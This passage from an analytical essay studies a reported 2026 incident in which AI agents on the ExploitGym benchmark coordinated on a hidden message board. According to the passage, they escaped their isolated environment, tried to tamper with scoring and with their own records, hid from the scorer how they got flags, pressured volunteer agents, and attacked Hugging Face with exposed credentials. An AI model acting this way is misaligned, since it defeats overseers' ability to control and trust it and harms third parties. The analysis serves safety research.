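Some of the tasks are impossible because the flaw doesn't give an attacker enough to reach the flag. According to Wijk and colleagues, the benchmark's creators estimate that this is true of roughly 30% to 40% of the tasks. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) remain unsolved by any model after many attempts. An agent can't easily tell from its failures alone whether a task is impossible or it has just been unlucky.

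At least one of these agents did better by studying the program. It concluded that its flaw could never reveal the flag, because the program threw away the output that the flaw affected. It then found a way to leave a message asking for help where other agents would see it. Within a few hours more than 50 agents were exchanging messages. Of the tasks they discussed, 93% came from the 198 that no model has solved, so the agents that looked for another way were mostly those with good reason to. (This is partly because agents with easier tasks could simply solve them.)

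Over the following days agents left their isolated environment and tried to interfere with the scoring and with the records of their own work.

### A correct answer that the agents rejected

Within an hour of the message board's creation, one agent suggested a way to work out the flag for any task. Another agent later got the real flag out of its own target and found that it matched the one the method gave. According to Greenblatt's short summary under the same title (2026), the agents had their universal answer within four hours.

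This check was sound, but it needed an answer already known to be right. One agent's success gave all the others that answer. A lone agent with an impossible task could not have done the check, and the agents that wrote checking programs for Yin and colleagues often lacked such an answer.

But the agents didn't think the answer would count. They had read the paper that introduced the benchmark, *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), which calls capturing the flag "a necessary but not sufficient condition for success". A second AI agent is meant to read the record of the run and decide whether the first used the intended flaw. The test instructions also said that any other approach would fail.

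As far as Wijk and colleagues could establish, OpenAI had never installed this second check. The agents could have scored perfectly by submitting the flags they had worked out.

Instead they kept searching for a way to make the answer acceptable. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had already seen its flag, because they assumed the scorer would detect where the flag first appeared in the record. Some warned newcomers not to look. About ten hours after the board began, the founder gave its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a much larger budget. It told the newer agent that the scorer was strict about how an agent obtained its flag, and the newer agent organised the work of hundreds of others around that belief.

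As selectors, the agents applied one real criterion and one imaginary one. They judged the real criterion correctly, but applying the imaginary one reduced their true acceptance rate *t* to zero for all answers obtained this way.

This may not have been bad judgement, because the agents had good evidence for their belief. The published results did leave out flags that models had captured through another flaw, and a person with the same documents would probably have expected the same check. An OpenAI employee could have settled the question by looking at the scoring program, so the agents' main problem was that they couldn't see the criterion for success, as in the experiment where an agent edited a website without seeing its sign-ups.

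An honest agent or a human employee can usually ask whoever set the task whether an answer counts, but these agents couldn't ask without revealing that they were cheating.

(The answer was wrong by the standard of the benchmark's designers, who wanted to know whether a model could exploit a particular flaw. It is a false rejection only because the agents were after a passing score.)

### How the rejection led to an attack

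The agents' inability to recognise success seems to have made them more dangerous in this incident, contrary to the conjecture's assumption that this handicap makes an agent less dangerous. If they had recognised on July 9 that they had what they needed, many would presumably have submitted it and stopped. Their search for information about the scorer led to the attack on Hugging Face. In Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), METR and Redwood Research say that nearly all of the agents' effort went into convincing the scorer that they had obtained the flag legitimately.

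OpenAI gives a somewhat different account, in which the agents were looking for solutions online. If that was their main motive, false rejection explains less of the attack. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It labelled 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as wanting solutions or records of earlier runs. When it had to choose one primary motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or earlier runs for about 30%. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully. They also note that the two motives are hard to separate, since an agent might want an earlier run to see how the scorer had treated it. The two accounts are probably closer than they look, because OpenAI also says that the models tried to hide from the scorer how they had obtained their answers.

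An agent that fails to recognise success doesn't necessarily give up. These agents were persistent and had large budgets. OpenAI found that an agent's chance of joining the message board and the attack could rise with the difficulty of its task and the amount of reasoning it did. A less persistent agent with the same mistaken belief might have stopped and reported failure, which would have been harmless.

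### Why the agents didn't just submit the answer

An agent could test whether the scorer would accept the answer by submitting it, but submitting ended the run, so the agent had one try and could not learn from it. An agent with budget left lost nothing by waiting, because it could still submit the doubtful answer at the last moment.

This policy is sensible for an agent that expects to choose when it stops. Its weakness showed early on July 12, when a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think something outside the agents shut them down, probably before they could submit anything. The researchers also didn't look closely at the submissions of agents that did reach the end, so nobody outside OpenAI can say how many agents submitted the answer and passed. The records show that the agents distrusted the answer, but some may still have used it.

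A trial submission would have been well worth making for the group, even if the agents gave the answer only a 5% chance of being accepted. An agent with an impossible task loses almost nothing by trying. The expected gain is up to 60 passes if 1,200 other agents would learn of an acceptance, but only 0.05 passes if none would. Nearly all the value of such an experiment depends on reporting the result, which was difficult because the agent that ran it no longer existed when the result came in.

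Some agents ran experiments anyway, putting their own tasks at risk and hoping that some information about the scoring would reach the others after they had gone. Several agents recruited volunteers, preferably ones with little budget left, and sometimes pressed them hard. One agent with a very large budget hesitated before agreeing, reasoning, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

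The agent thought it had almost no chance of succeeding because it had seen its own flag and believed this would disqualify it. The false rejection therefore did a second kind of damage, because an agent convinced that it has already failed has nothing to lose and will take risks it would otherwise avoid.

The experiments produced little. Early volunteers set off false alarms by triggering their own signals and had to apologise to the board. A few got something back, and one, with help from at least half a dozen others, revealed part of how the scoring program ran. Wijk and colleagues describe no experiment from which the others learned whether a volunteer had passed.

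One agent considered another experiment of this kind as it prepared to submit. It estimated that the experiment would help in less than 5% of cases and might spoil the submission more than 20% of the time, so it dropped the idea. Its figures were guesses, but it was right to weigh a doubtful benefit against the harm of a wrong choice, as a selector should.

### Steps with an immediate result

The same agents were good at recognising success when an attempt had a visible effect. On July 10 one of them found working Hugging Face credentials left exposed on the internet and immediately posted them to the board. Early the next morning it found a way to read data on Hugging Face's servers, and another agent reproduced the result and then posted it for the rest. The share of agents on the board taking part in the attack then rose from about 20% to more than 90%.

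Sharing made each such check more valuable, because once one agent finds the working credential among the useless ones, a thousand agents can use it. The group needs only one success and one reliable test, whereas separate agents would each need their own. The agents did this sorting themselves, though in a criminal gang a person might do it.

The agents could also try one idea after another at this stage because a failure rarely had consequences. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity inside its own systems only on July 19, about eleven days after the message board began and several days after the attack had ended. The chance *d* that one failure ends the venture was close to zero for most of these steps, but close to one for submitting an answer, where the agents got stuck.

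Every visible step in the attack could succeed without bringing the agents nearer to their goal. Many agents had no clear idea how access to Hugging Face would help. Some hoped that the scorer, or the programs they had been told to break into, might run on its servers, but Wijk and colleagues couldn't find out why they believed this. The agents that looked for such a connection found no evidence of one. Activity fell, partly because so many runs had ended and partly because the attack was producing nothing useful about the scorer. Similarly, the agents in AISI's simulated networks completed many steps of an attack that then failed.

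### Beliefs that were slow to test

The board was less reliable on questions that took hours to answer. An agent's working environment sometimes restarted without warning, and the agents wanted to predict when this would happen. They first blamed a shortage of memory, but dropped that theory as more restarts occurred and agents reported cases that didn't fit. Then one agent announced, on very little data, that the restarts came at regular intervals, and told others to prepare for the next one. It didn't come when predicted, and other agents quickly corrected the claim. A later agent calculated an interval from just two large waves of restarts and persuaded others to hurry their plans, but its forecast was also wrong.

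In both cases the outcome eventually exposed the error, though sometimes only after somebody had acted on it. No outcome ever tested the agents' belief about the scorer. Their agreement added little evidence, because about 95% of them ran on the same model, an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and they had drawn their conclusion from one paper. When a second agent tries the same credential and it works, that does add evidence, because the result comes from Hugging Face's computers rather than the model's opinion.

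Agents also need to know who posted a confirmation before they can rely on it. Anyone could post under any name, and on July 13 one agent accidentally impersonated another and set off an action that nobody wanted. Agents then began adding cryptographic signatures to important messages. By the end of that day, 19 agents had published keys and together signed 429 messages. At least one agent considered verifying a signature, went ahead without doing so, and then told the board that it had acted on signed authority.

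The agents could misread even an immediate signal if it had more than one possible cause. When Hugging Face locked them out on July 13, one agent correctly reported that its credential no longer worked. Another attributed an error message to maintenance or heavy traffic and decided to wait for the service to recover. It could tell that its access had failed, but not that the defenders had found the intrusion.

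Misjudging the effect of an action can matter as much as misjudging whether it worked. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes behaviour such as Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have, and rates it far less severe than cybersecurity incidents the company had reported in July and September. In its September assessment of those incidents, Anthropic altered a transcript to make it clearer to Claude Mythos 5 that it was not in a simulation. The model acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions.

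An agent that mistakes the real internet for a simulation treats live attempts as private ones, so it will underestimate the consequences of failure. But the model here continued even after the belief was corrected. Anthropic's cases each involved a single copy of Claude that kept to the exercise it had been given and in some cases tried to stop, so they provide little evidence about shared confirmation.

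### How far the incident can be generalised

OpenAI ran these agents without the safeguards that it uses in its products. When it later measured how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym, the set-up and instructions used for ChatGPT could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. These changed what the agents would do, but the measurement does not show how well the agents could tell whether they had succeeded. A misaligned agent that escaped its developer's control would not have those instructions either.

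The goal was also unusual, because a test score depends on a rule that somebody else has written and can keep secret. An agent that wanted Hugging Face's data for its own purposes would have known on July 11 that it was getting some. The incident may therefore exaggerate how hard it is for an agent with its own aim to recognise success. It would exaggerate less if that aim depended on other people's reactions or on staying undetected.

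One incident with one main model is not enough to estimate a *t* or an *f* that would apply to other agents. The records are also incomplete, since almost all of those that Wijk and colleagues studied date from July 7 to July 13, the end of the period that OpenAI set for them. OpenAI has said that agents were using unsanctioned message boards in training from May and kept compromising its own systems after July 13. If any agents later discovered that the scorer had no second check, Wijk and colleagues would not have seen it.

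Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the three investigators could read only small parts of them and left most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5% of the agents in the incident had run on the same model. The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages of reports. The investigators checked what they could, but found the reports hard to follow and the original messages hard to interpret without context. They warn that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and that it may have made the agents' coordination look more impressive than it was.

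The investigators caught some of the analysis agents' errors only late. One agent invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Another left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time.
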